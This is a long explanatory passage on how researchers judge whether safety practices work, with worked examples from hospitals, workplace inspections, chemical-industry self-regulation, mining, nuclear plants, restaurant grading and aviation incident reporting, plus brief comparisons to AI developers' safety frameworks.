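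Even in a randomised trial, hospitals that don't adopt the practice being tested may improve too. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised trial of emergency teams for hospital patients who suddenly deteriorate. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care fell by 0.39 per thousand admissions in hospitals that introduced the teams, and by 1.41 in those that didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. When hospitals are already improving, a fair comparison measures what a practice adds to their other efforts, which may be much less than it would achieve without those efforts.

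Some of the null results in the Safer Patients Initiative are also less conclusive than they sound. One measure was how often staff used a recommended score to judge the severity of pneumonia:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programme hospitals | 2.0% (1 of 50 patients) | 41.7% (25 of 60) | +39.7 points |
| Control hospitals | 1.9% (1 of 52 patients) | 21.4% (12 of 56) | +19.5 points |

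The programme hospitals improved by 20 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With one patient in each group at the start, the study was unlikely to measure relative improvement precisely. The 99 per cent confidence interval for the programme hospitals' improvement in odds runs from less than half that of the control hospitals to eleven times as much. The result weakly suggests that the programme helped and gives no evidence that it didn't. Other measures had almost no room for improvement. For instance, over 94 per cent of surgical patients were already getting the right antibiotics.

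One result did favour the programme. Among the medical patients whose notes the evaluators reviewed, deaths fell from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent in programme hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 per cent in control hospitals (p = 0.043). But the reviewers judged fewer than 8 per cent of the deaths avoidable. Even if better care had prevented every avoidable death in the programme hospitals, mortality there would have fallen by about 0.8 points, rather than the observed 4.2. Chance or a change in the kind of patients is a more likely explanation than the programme, especially since the evaluators tested dozens of outcomes.

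### Did the practice fail, or did hospitals adopt it only on paper?

A null result can mean that a practice doesn't work or that people didn't follow it. Suppose a checklist prevents 30 per cent of complications when a team uses it properly, but after a mandate only a fifth of teams do so and the rest tick the boxes without doing the checks. Complications then fall by 0.2 × 30 = 6 per cent. Ontario's data are equally compatible with a fall of that size and with a checklist that does nothing however carefully people use it.

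Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. In Norway, trained staff who recorded their use of each part as they went completed the whole checklist in 73 per cent of operations. It would be surprising if a hundred Ontario hospitals had really done so much better, so staff there may have ticked the boxes without doing all the checks. That could explain why Ontario saw no clear improvement, but the Ontario study didn't observe what happened in the operating rooms.

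Comparing operations where staff used the checklist properly with those where they didn't brings back the problem that the lottery removed. In Norway, 11.5 per cent of operations with the full checklist had complications. The published totals imply a rate of about 15 per cent for the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of it. Part of that gap may be the benefit of using the whole checklist. But teams may also skip steps when a patient is bleeding badly, and such patients have more complications anyway. Counting every operation after the starting date, whether or not staff followed the checklist, keeps the comparison fair. It measures the effect of introducing the checklist, which is smaller than the effect of using it if some teams don't use it.

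A regulator considering a mandate needs to know what effect a practice will have as hospitals actually carry it out, while a hospital deciding whether to train its surgeons needs to know what proper use can achieve. For surgical checklists, the Ontario results are the better guide for the regulator and the Norwegian results for the hospital, so the two may not conflict. South Carolina tried to bring actual use closer to proper use with a twelve-part programme for introducing the checklist, which *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes as a response to uneven results from large rollouts. But hospitals chose whether to join, so those that did may have been the ones most likely to improve anyway.

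Researchers can learn more from a null result if they measure adoption separately, preferably by watching staff at work. Evaluators did this in the first phase of the Safer Patients Initiative. They compared four programme hospitals with 18 others, and only one of 11 staff survey measures changed in the programme's favour, according to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*. They also found, from interviews and ward observations, that the hospitals had struggled to put the programme into practice. Matching Michigan's evaluators didn't ask units whether they followed the precautions, because they couldn't check the answers. They therefore couldn't tell whether the training had failed to change what staff did, or had changed it while untrained units were making the same changes.

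## What have natural experiments shown about safety practices in other industries?

The hospitals in the Norwegian checklist trial let researchers draw lots to decide who started using the checklist first. Mines and chemical plants rarely allow this, so researchers who study them look for natural experiments. These are quasi-experiments in which a law, a sale or a lottery run by someone else has already decided which organisations a practice reaches. These substitutes for random assignment vary greatly in quality, from a real lottery to little more than the date an organisation was certified.

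### Random inspections

Inspectors often visit workplaces where somebody has just been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others whether or not inspections work. But from 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety agency also inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that had no such inspection, matched by industry and region and as closely as possible by size. Relative to the comparison workplaces, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.

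The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs. Levine (2012), in congressional testimony under the same title, explained that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the employer to complete them, which can make it look as if the inspection caused injuries. After the federal regulator fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled.

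The evidence for the title's "no detectable job loss" is stronger than the evidence that sales did not fall. The estimated effect on employment was a rise of 2.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.8. For sales the interval runs from −8.4 to 8.8 per cent, so a substantial fall is still possible.

Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but the US Department of Labor classed it as non-experimental and rated its evidence "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the inspection agency drew firms, so they couldn't tell which firms had been in the lottery and lost. They chose comparison firms from all those that weren't inspected, and these may have included some that were drawn in the lottery but skipped by the inspector. In the study's favour, the two groups had similar injuries and injury trends before the inspections.

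The same three researchers later studied randomly assigned inspections for which the workplaces not chosen were also known. Each year the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces it would visit. In the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, being chosen reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3 per cent over four years (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years, or 2.4 injuries.

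Part of the gap between 3 and 9 per cent arises because some of the chosen workplaces weren't inspected and some of the others were. Johnson and colleagues show in their appendix that, three years after the year of the lottery, 78 per cent of the chosen workplaces had been inspected under the programme, as had 24 per cent of the others. The lottery therefore changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about 54 per cent of cases. Dividing 3 by 0.54, as in the Israeli study of cyber attacks, gives a reduction of roughly 6 per cent for each inspection. The longer period and other changes in the analysis presumably account for the rest of the gap. An effect of this size is modest, but it is large for a visit that cost OSHA about $3,400.

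OSHA's lists also had cut-offs, which allowed a regression discontinuity analysis. Workplaces with injury rates just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below, and they had 7 per cent fewer serious injuries the following year (p = 0.02). The effect is in the same direction as in the lottery, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the software produced the result.

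Johnson and colleagues then compared uninspected workplaces on either side of the cut-offs to see whether the threat of an inspection was enough to reduce injuries. They found no difference. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, so most of them had no special reason to feel threatened. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a publicised threat would do.

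The federal study relied on injury figures from employers, a weakness the Californian study avoided. An employer might hide injuries after an inspection to avoid another, or record more of them because the inspector complained about the log. The researchers used serious injuries partly because these are harder to leave out, and earlier audits had found little misreporting. Together, the two studies make a good case for inspections in dangerous industries, since the Californian study had better injury records but weaker random assignment than the federal one.

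### Do safety certificates make workplaces safer?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety. It required certified workplaces to have certain processes and procedures, but not a particular injury rate. A buyer choosing a supplier wants to know whether certified workplaces are safer, while a regulator thinking of requiring certification wants to know whether it made them safer.

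*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used American data from 1995 to 2016 to examine whether safer workplaces are more likely to get certified and whether certification makes workplaces safer. Workplaces that later got certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. The researchers then matched certified workplaces to similar uncertified ones and compared changes over time. They estimated that certification reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent.

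Workplaces chose whether to seek certification, though, rather than being assigned it by a lottery or rule. The estimate is therefore reliable only if workplaces with similar recorded characteristics are also similar in whatever leads some of them to seek it. If a company hires an excellent safety manager who both reduces injuries and applies for the certificate, the estimate will wrongly attribute that reduction to the certificate.

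A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), used insurance records to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification and was 15 per cent lower three years after it, so certification may not explain the difference.

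This may mean that already safe workplaces seek certificates and the certificates do nothing. Or workplaces may improve safety while preparing for the audit, so that the benefit comes before the certificate and a comparison that starts two years earlier could miss it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when each workplace began preparing. Differences in the outcomes measured may also explain some of the disagreement with the American study. The Danish insurance register covers accidents, while the American figures include illnesses and come from a survey that relies on employers' logs.

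The choice of outcome mattered in a study of Alberta, Canada, where employers can earn a certificate by passing a safety audit. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, found that certified firms had 14 per cent fewer injuries that kept workers off the job than matched firms. But they had only 3 per cent fewer disabling injuries, a category that also includes injuries after which workers returned to lighter duties.

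For example, suppose uncertified firms have 100 disabling injuries, of which 50 lead to time off and 50 to lighter duties. Comparable certified firms would then have 97, of which 43 lead to time off and 54 to lighter duties. That is only three fewer injuries in total, with four more people on lighter duties. McLeod and colleagues suggest that some of the fall in time off came from giving injured workers lighter duties. Employers had a reason to do this, since certified firms can get up to 20 per cent off their insurance premiums if they reduce the cost of claims.

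Among certified firms, those with lower audit scores had more injuries, so the audit seems to measure real differences in safety. This pattern didn't hold for the smallest employers, whose scores bunched near 100 per cent. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the audit is good at identifying safer firms, but they warn against assuming that certification made them safer. The result is useful to insurers, but regulators deciding whether to make certification compulsory would need to know whether it reduces injuries.

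Even a comparison of trends is misleading for schemes that admit only firms that have improved. Levine gives the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which require members to have a below-average injury rate. Suppose 90 firms with 10 injuries each adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, by luck, 30 of them have 7 injuries, 30 still have 10, and 30 have 13. Only the 30 with 7 can join. Members will appear to have cut their injuries by 30 per cent, although the average across all 90 firms is still 10. A fair comparison would include every firm that tried the methods.

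### One programme, two verdicts

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member company had to take part. The codes didn't set targets for results, companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association didn't expel any company for falling short.

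*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Members started out dirtier than other companies of their size and type, and then improved more slowly.

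Companies chose whether to belong, so this comparison has no source of random variation. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving. The estimate had the same sign but was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this second comparison had little data to draw on. King and Lenox were less confident that the programme had slowed members down than that it had failed to help them improve faster than non-members.

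The non-members may also have been a poor comparison group. They began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution among the non-members, whose record was supposed to show what would have happened without the programme.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for companies' choice to join Responsible Care. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the reasoning with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. Pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct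 reason to pollute less in Louisiana, so any change there should come from the programme. For companies with only one plant, the study used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the industry, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

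The instruments could fail in different ways. If Dow's engineers apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, local pressure reduces pollution elsewhere. That would make the effect of membership look better than it is, so it can't explain an increase in pollution. But long-standing members of a trade association may have older plants that are harder to clean up, which could explain an increase. The size of the effect isn't settled either. The earlier draft used fewer plants and found no reliable average effect, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent.

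The same two economists then studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), counting those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their instrument for membership in Responsible Care was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of certain hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share could sign up to Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost. The economists argue that the share affects accidents only through membership, because equipment for cleaning exhaust air does not stop a tank from exploding.

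| | Pollution | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 3,278 | 2,963 |
| Members compared with non-members, before any correction for joining | Dirtier for their size and type | 1.59 against 1.12 accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Estimated effect of membership, using instruments | 15.9% more | 69.3% fewer |

The raw accident rates come from a presentation of the same work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* As with cybersecurity in Israel, the sign of the association reversed once the researchers corrected for which organisations adopt the practice.

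The estimate of 69.3 per cent is doubtful. It implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members. Members did run bigger and more hazardous plants, but that is a very large difference to attribute to factors the researchers couldn't observe. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. When the economists matched similar plants instead of using the instrument, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, rather than 2.99. Given members' actual rate of 1.59, that would be a reduction of about 30 per cent. The instrument may also be flawed, because the share of hazardous air pollutants depends on which chemicals a company handles, and some are more likely to explode than others.

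Still, the programme could easily have had opposite effects on accidents and pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents are expensive for companies, and that managers can prevent some of them just by being attentive. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and companies had less to gain from it because several of the chemicals in the emissions data were unregulated. A company that signs a code covering both will tend to focus on preventing accidents, because that saves it money.

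Studying only one of these outcomes would have led to a confident conclusion about whether Responsible Care works, while averaging the two in an index might have shown no effect. Researchers need to choose the outcome before they see the results, and regulators should ask for studies that measure the outcome they want to change, such as the number of explosions.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

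An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That July, Congress included a short section on mines in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about financial regulation. The section required mine owners that file reports with the American securities regulator to include safety information in them, such as serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths. The mine safety regulator already published this information on its website, so researchers could test whether putting a safety record in front of investors changes anything when the record is already public.

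Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports*, studied a US law requiring companies that file public financial reports to include their mines' safety records in them. They compared mines whose owners file these reports with mines whose owners don't, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the affected mines relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent, as you would expect if the mines were taking more care.

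The law's timing is the main problem, because the disaster that prompted it also led regulators to crack down on dangerous mines. The owner of Upper Big Branch was a listed company, so other listed owners may have responded more strongly to the disaster or the crackdown than unlisted ones did. If so, a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include that response in the effect of the new disclosures. Under-reporting is less of a worry, because inspectors write the citations, and these fell by about as much as the injuries that operators report themselves. The law also didn't require owners to disclose ordinary injuries, so it gave them little new reason to hide any.

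Allmendinger and colleagues cite the fall in mine injuries as a sign that disclosure could push AI companies to reduce risks. But the mine law listed what owners had to report, while the rules for AI companies let each company decide whether an incident matters enough to investors to report.

### Nuclear reactors with new owners

Around 2000, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities could usually recover their costs from customers, but the new owners kept any money they saved, so critics feared they would spend less on safety.

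Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the safety of reactors that utilities sold and reactors that they kept, before and after the sales. The sales resulted largely from state electricity policy, which legislators didn't base on the safety records of particular reactors. Safety didn't get worse at the sold reactors, and it improved on some measures.

The new owners also ran their reactors more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. A reactor that runs 10 per cent more hours with the same number of safety events has about 9 per cent fewer events per hour of operation. Owners may also have had a financial reason to improve safety, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down and many of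 the faults that shut one down are also safety problems.

Hausman could study unplanned shutdowns and other events that happen often enough to count, but not meltdowns. Fifty reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, having no meltdowns in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per 1,000 reactor-years. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, so the risk could have been sixty times the benchmark even with no meltdowns on record. The study is reassuring about everyday operations, but this extends to catastrophes only if the habits that prevent routine failures also prevent meltdowns.

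### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Restaurants had to display the grade if they were outside any city or in a city that had adopted the county's rule. Elsewhere, display was at first voluntary. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and found that the grades reduced admissions by 20 per cent. The result became a standard example of how publishing information can make people safer.

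Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of legally reportable illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. As the outbreak faded, hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles much as they did in other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed how they graded restaurants.

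Difference-in-differences relies on an assumption called parallel trends, that without the practice the adopters' outcomes would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. The role of the assumption is clear from what the method calculates:

estimate = effect on adopters + (change adopters would have had anyway − change in comparison group)

Parallel trends means that the part in brackets is zero. In these invented figures, 100 is the normal number of admissions in each place and the grades do nothing:

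| | Before grades | After grades | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 125 | 100 | −25 |
| Distant counties | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Neighbouring county without grades | 125 | 100 | −25 |

Comparing Los Angeles with the distant counties gives an effect of −25, a fall of 20 per cent, but all of it comes from the bracketed term: −25 = 0 + (−25 − 0). The estimate is wrong because the outbreak was temporary and affected only one side of the comparison. The higher number of admissions in Los Angeles at the start isn't a problem, since the method allows for permanent differences between places.

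The bottom row is a placebo test, in which researchers apply the same calculation to a place where the practice can't have had an effect. If they still find an effect, something other than the practice is producing it. A longer history would also show that 125 was unusual, just as it would for a company's unlucky year.

Neither check can prove that the assumption holds, because it concerns what would have happened without the practice after it began. Two groups can follow the same trend for a decade and then diverge in the month a law takes effect, for a reason unrelated to the law. The crackdown after Upper Big Branch is a serious concern for the mine study because it could have caused such a divergence, and no amount of earlier data would remove that doubt entirely.

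Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose injuries fall from 20 to 10 at companies that adopt a practice and from 10 to 5 at companies that don't. The adopters had the larger drop, by 5 injuries, but injuries fell by half in both groups, so on a percentage scale the practice appears to have had no effect. Researchers have to decide which scale makes sense before they see the results, and large and small companies usually differ enough for the choice to matter.

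Ho and colleagues discredited the best evidence that hygiene grades keep people out of hospital, which had convinced many people for sixteen years. They didn't show that the grades are useless.

### What made some of these studies more convincing

The better studies had many sites, outcomes that someone outside the company recorded, and a rule the company didn't control, though few had all three.

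| | Who recorded the outcome | What decided which sites were affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Californian inspections | Insurance system | Lottery |
| Federal inspections | Employers | Lottery |
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Employers | The company's choice |
| Responsible Care | Companies, in reports to regulators | The company's choice |
| Mine disclosures | Inspectors (citations) and operators (injuries) | Federal law |
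| Reactor sales | Operators and the nuclear regulator | State policy and sales |
| Restaurant grades | Hospitals | County and city rules |

How much these studies can show seems to depend most on who decided which companies adopted a practice. Where companies chose for themselves, researchers had to rely on matching or on debatable instrumental variables, and two careful teams could disagree about whether certificates have any effect. Records kept outside the company matter more when a practice changes how the company counts incidents, as inspections and insurance discounts do.

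But the restaurant study had nearly everything on the list: thousands of restaurants, hospital records of the illnesses, and local governments that decided where restaurants had to display their grades. All those restaurants were in one county, though, so a single outbreak could affect all of them at once. California's inspectors visited firms across the state, and each firm was compared with others in its own region, so a local shock would tend to affect both the inspected firm and its comparison. When a rule applies to one place or one company, the number of sites inside it is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence there is. A study would need several counties that introduced grades in different years to show whether illness falls each time.

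## What can incident databases teach if rates cannot be compared?

Airlines count their flights and can't easily hide a crash, so aviation should be the easiest industry in which to compare organisations. In 2025, airlines that had passed the safety audit of their trade body, the International Air Transport Association, had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 at other airlines, according to InTravel Report (2026). Given 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights overall, those rates imply about 30 accidents in the first group and 21 in the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But audited airlines may also have newer aircraft and stricter regulators, and the audit, like the AI Safety Index, combines many practices.

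A database that is useless for ranking companies can still help show which safety practices work. Investigators establish how a particular kind of accident happens, someone makes a change that should prevent it, and researchers check whether such accidents become rarer. This method depends more on detailed accounts of single events than on rates.

### The crew that missed the mountain

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the air traffic controller had misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their own company, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

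The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has filled that gap since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they consider unsafe, whether or not it caused harm. In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for people who unintentionally broke a rule, if they report within 10 days and have no violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and later destroys the original report.

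Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order a fix. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts. One alert that year concerned a holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while they wait) that ran in one direction on the pilots' chart and in another on the controllers' chart. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said it should be corrected by October. A single report was enough to act on, however common or rare such errors were, because anyone could verify it by comparing the two charts.

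We can learn much less from the number of reports. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, advises caution about statistical claims based only on how often something appears in the reports. The waiver probably also skews the mix of reports towards events that could bring a penalty, since a pilot gains protection by reporting straying from an assigned altitude but not by reporting a badly lit taxiway.

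### Warning pilots about the ground

Flight 514 was a case of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, a device that sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Some airlines had already installed the system voluntarily after earlier crashes, including one in the Florida Everglades in which the crew failed to notice that the autopilot had disconnected. The FAA made the system compulsory for American airlines in 1974.

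The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below. The Flight Safety Foundation says it helped to reduce terrain accidents but gave little warning of steeply rising ground. To address this weakness, Honeywell developed an enhanced version in the 1990s that can warn of terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map. According to *SE001*, a report on the technology, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, asked the FAA to examine the new system and require it if it worked. Two studies for the FAA concluded that it could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they analysed, and on 29 March 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring it.

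Terrain accidents have become much rarer among airlines. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports an 87 per cent lower rate of fatal terrain accidents for third-generation airliners than for second-generation ones. NBAA (2026), the trade association for American business aviation, credits terrain warnings with a 98 per cent fall in airline terrain accidents over two decades. Outside the airlines, business jets and turboprops still had 38 terrain accidents from 2017 to 2025, in which 114 people died.

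Neither percentage measures the effect of the warnings alone. Airbus attributes its 87 per cent to the warnings together with computers that manage the flight path and cockpit screens that show pilots where they are. NBAA's two decades begin around 2006, several years after the FAA's rule, so its figure doesn't compare the periods before and after the rule.

### Why this is better evidence than the audit figures

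The case for terrain warnings is still much stronger than the case for the airline audit, because the explanation of how they work predicts a particular pattern. Terrain accidents should fall in aircraft that have the device, after they get it, and other kinds of accident shouldn't fall nearly as much. Here are some invented figures, in accidents per 100 million flights:

| | Before the device | After | Change |
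| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain accidents, aircraft that get the device | 20 | 3 | −85% |
| Other accidents, same aircraft | 80 | 60 | −25% |
| Terrain accidents, aircraft that never get it | 50 | 45 | −10% |

Suppose better training and maintenance would have cut terrain accidents from 20 to 15, the same 25 per cent reduction as for other accidents. There were 3, so the device prevented 12 of the 15, or 80 per cent. This is difference-in-differences on a percentage scale, with other kinds of accident as the comparison group. Good management could explain a lower accident rate at audited airlines, but it can't easily explain this pattern. Any other cause would have to affect terrain accidents in particular, mainly in aircraft with the device, and from about the date the device was introduced.

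Real data of this kind are less tidy. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, a study of terrain accidents, found an improvement after terrain warnings became compulsory in commercial aircraft. Most terrain accidents have involved general aviation, such as private flying, which the requirement didn't fully cover. This is what we would expect if the warnings worked, but private pilots differ from airline pilots in so many ways that only the trends in the two groups are worth comparing.

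Other changes at the same time can still mislead researchers if they prevent the same kind of accident. Cockpit screens with good maps should also reduce terrain accidents, and they arrived in many of the same aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that in response to Flight 514, the FAA ordered ground-proximity warnings, an incident reporting system and new requirements for how pilots and controllers handle approach clearances. Any of the three might have saved the flight, so researchers can't tell from dates alone how much each one helped.

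Hindsight also weakens the estimate that the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of past accidents, because whoever made it already knew how each flight had ended. The estimate also assumes that crews would have obeyed the alarm, but pilots who have heard many false alarms may not. In 2026 NBAA was still surveying operators about why crews do or don't comply.

Investigators also mostly see the flights that went wrong. Like IBM's figure on AI access controls, a finding that crews were tired in six of ten crashes means little without the same figure for safe flights. The argument for terrain warnings depends less on this comparison, since it's obvious why pilots who don't know about a mountain fail to avoid it. But a crew that hears the alarm and climbs away leaves no accident to investigate, so accident reports will contain the device's failures and few of its successes.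 Near-miss reports and flight recorders can supply some of the missing cases.

### A required practice with little evidence behind it

Unlike a terrain warning, which does one job, a safety management system is a set of processes for finding hazards, reducing risks, assigning responsibility and checking the results. Australia has required one at airlines with scheduled services since 2009. The FAA began requiring them at American airlines in 2015 and extended the requirement in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation*.

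*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, identified 37 relevant articles out of 2,009. Only 14 of those concerned systems meant to prevent rare disasters, while the rest dealt with injuries to workers. Three were about aviation and none about railways. Eighteen relied entirely on people's own accounts of safety, and the only randomised trial, at 15 manufacturing sites, didn't report whether safety outcomes had improved.

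Most of the 15 studies with objective data on workers' safety found benefits, but their findings differed on which parts of the system mattered. In one study, the important parts were incident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives. In another, they were hazard identification and health promotion. Only four studies had objective data on rare disasters. In one of them, a standard audit of European plants did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances, although it had some success in predicting self-reported accident rates. This could be expected if the audit and the self-reports overstated safety in the same way.

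Thomas nevertheless writes in his summary that safety management systems "appear to reduce accidents", while in his discussion he says that even the latest research can't adequately answer whether they do. The discussion is closer to the evidence. Thomas also argues that some measures need no trial, just as nobody runs a trial of parachutes. That is a fair defence of the parts with an obvious mechanism, such as investigating an accident to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't show that the whole package works. He warns that as the list of components grows, organisations may spread their effort too thinly and become less safe.

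Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Measuring safety in aviation* (Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues, 2017) looked for links between safety management activity and safety outcomes at seven European airlines. It found few, and some contradicted each other, though a sample of seven is too small to rule out a real benefit. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* (2018) reports that many experts believe in the approach but that a lack of statistics makes its effect hard to demonstrate. The ATSB's new *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* is looking for common deficiencies in airlines' systems, after several investigations found serious problems with how airlines used them. The study may well lead to better systems, but it won't measure how many accidents they prevent.

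An AI developer's safety framework is much more like a safety management system than a terrain warning. It combines many commitments that are supposed to reduce many risks, so we can't predict from it which kind of incident should become rarer, or when. A regulator that requires frameworks could easily be in the ATSB's position ten years later. Individual commitments that target a known kind of failure would be easier to evaluate.

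### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

Reports of near misses help only if somebody recognises the danger. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study which events the airlines learned from. Their regressions compared each airline with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between airlines, such as a hub in a snowy city. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger.

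Some of an airline's improvement after its own accidents could be a return to normal after an unlucky year. That can't explain why an airline improves after a competitor's crash, although new industry-wide rules might. The contrast between the two kinds of near miss is more useful for designing a reporting system. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned when a near miss belonged to a recognised category and people knew that such events had caused accidents before.

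Incident databases can miss risky practices that have not yet caused an accident. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without trouble, and each safe landing could seem like proof that it was acceptable.

Even a well-measured near miss can be ambiguous. One study of airport surveillance data counted how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. In a month, this happened in 21 of 253,360 interactions between aircraft at Atlanta and 6 of 64,607 at Minneapolis. Georgetown University describes the near-collisions as 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta, but on these figures they were about 11 per cent less frequent per interaction. Madsen and colleagues ask whether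 a high number means that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together. The count can't show which, but an account of what the pilots and controllers saw and did in each case might.

### Finding the cause when an AI agent fails

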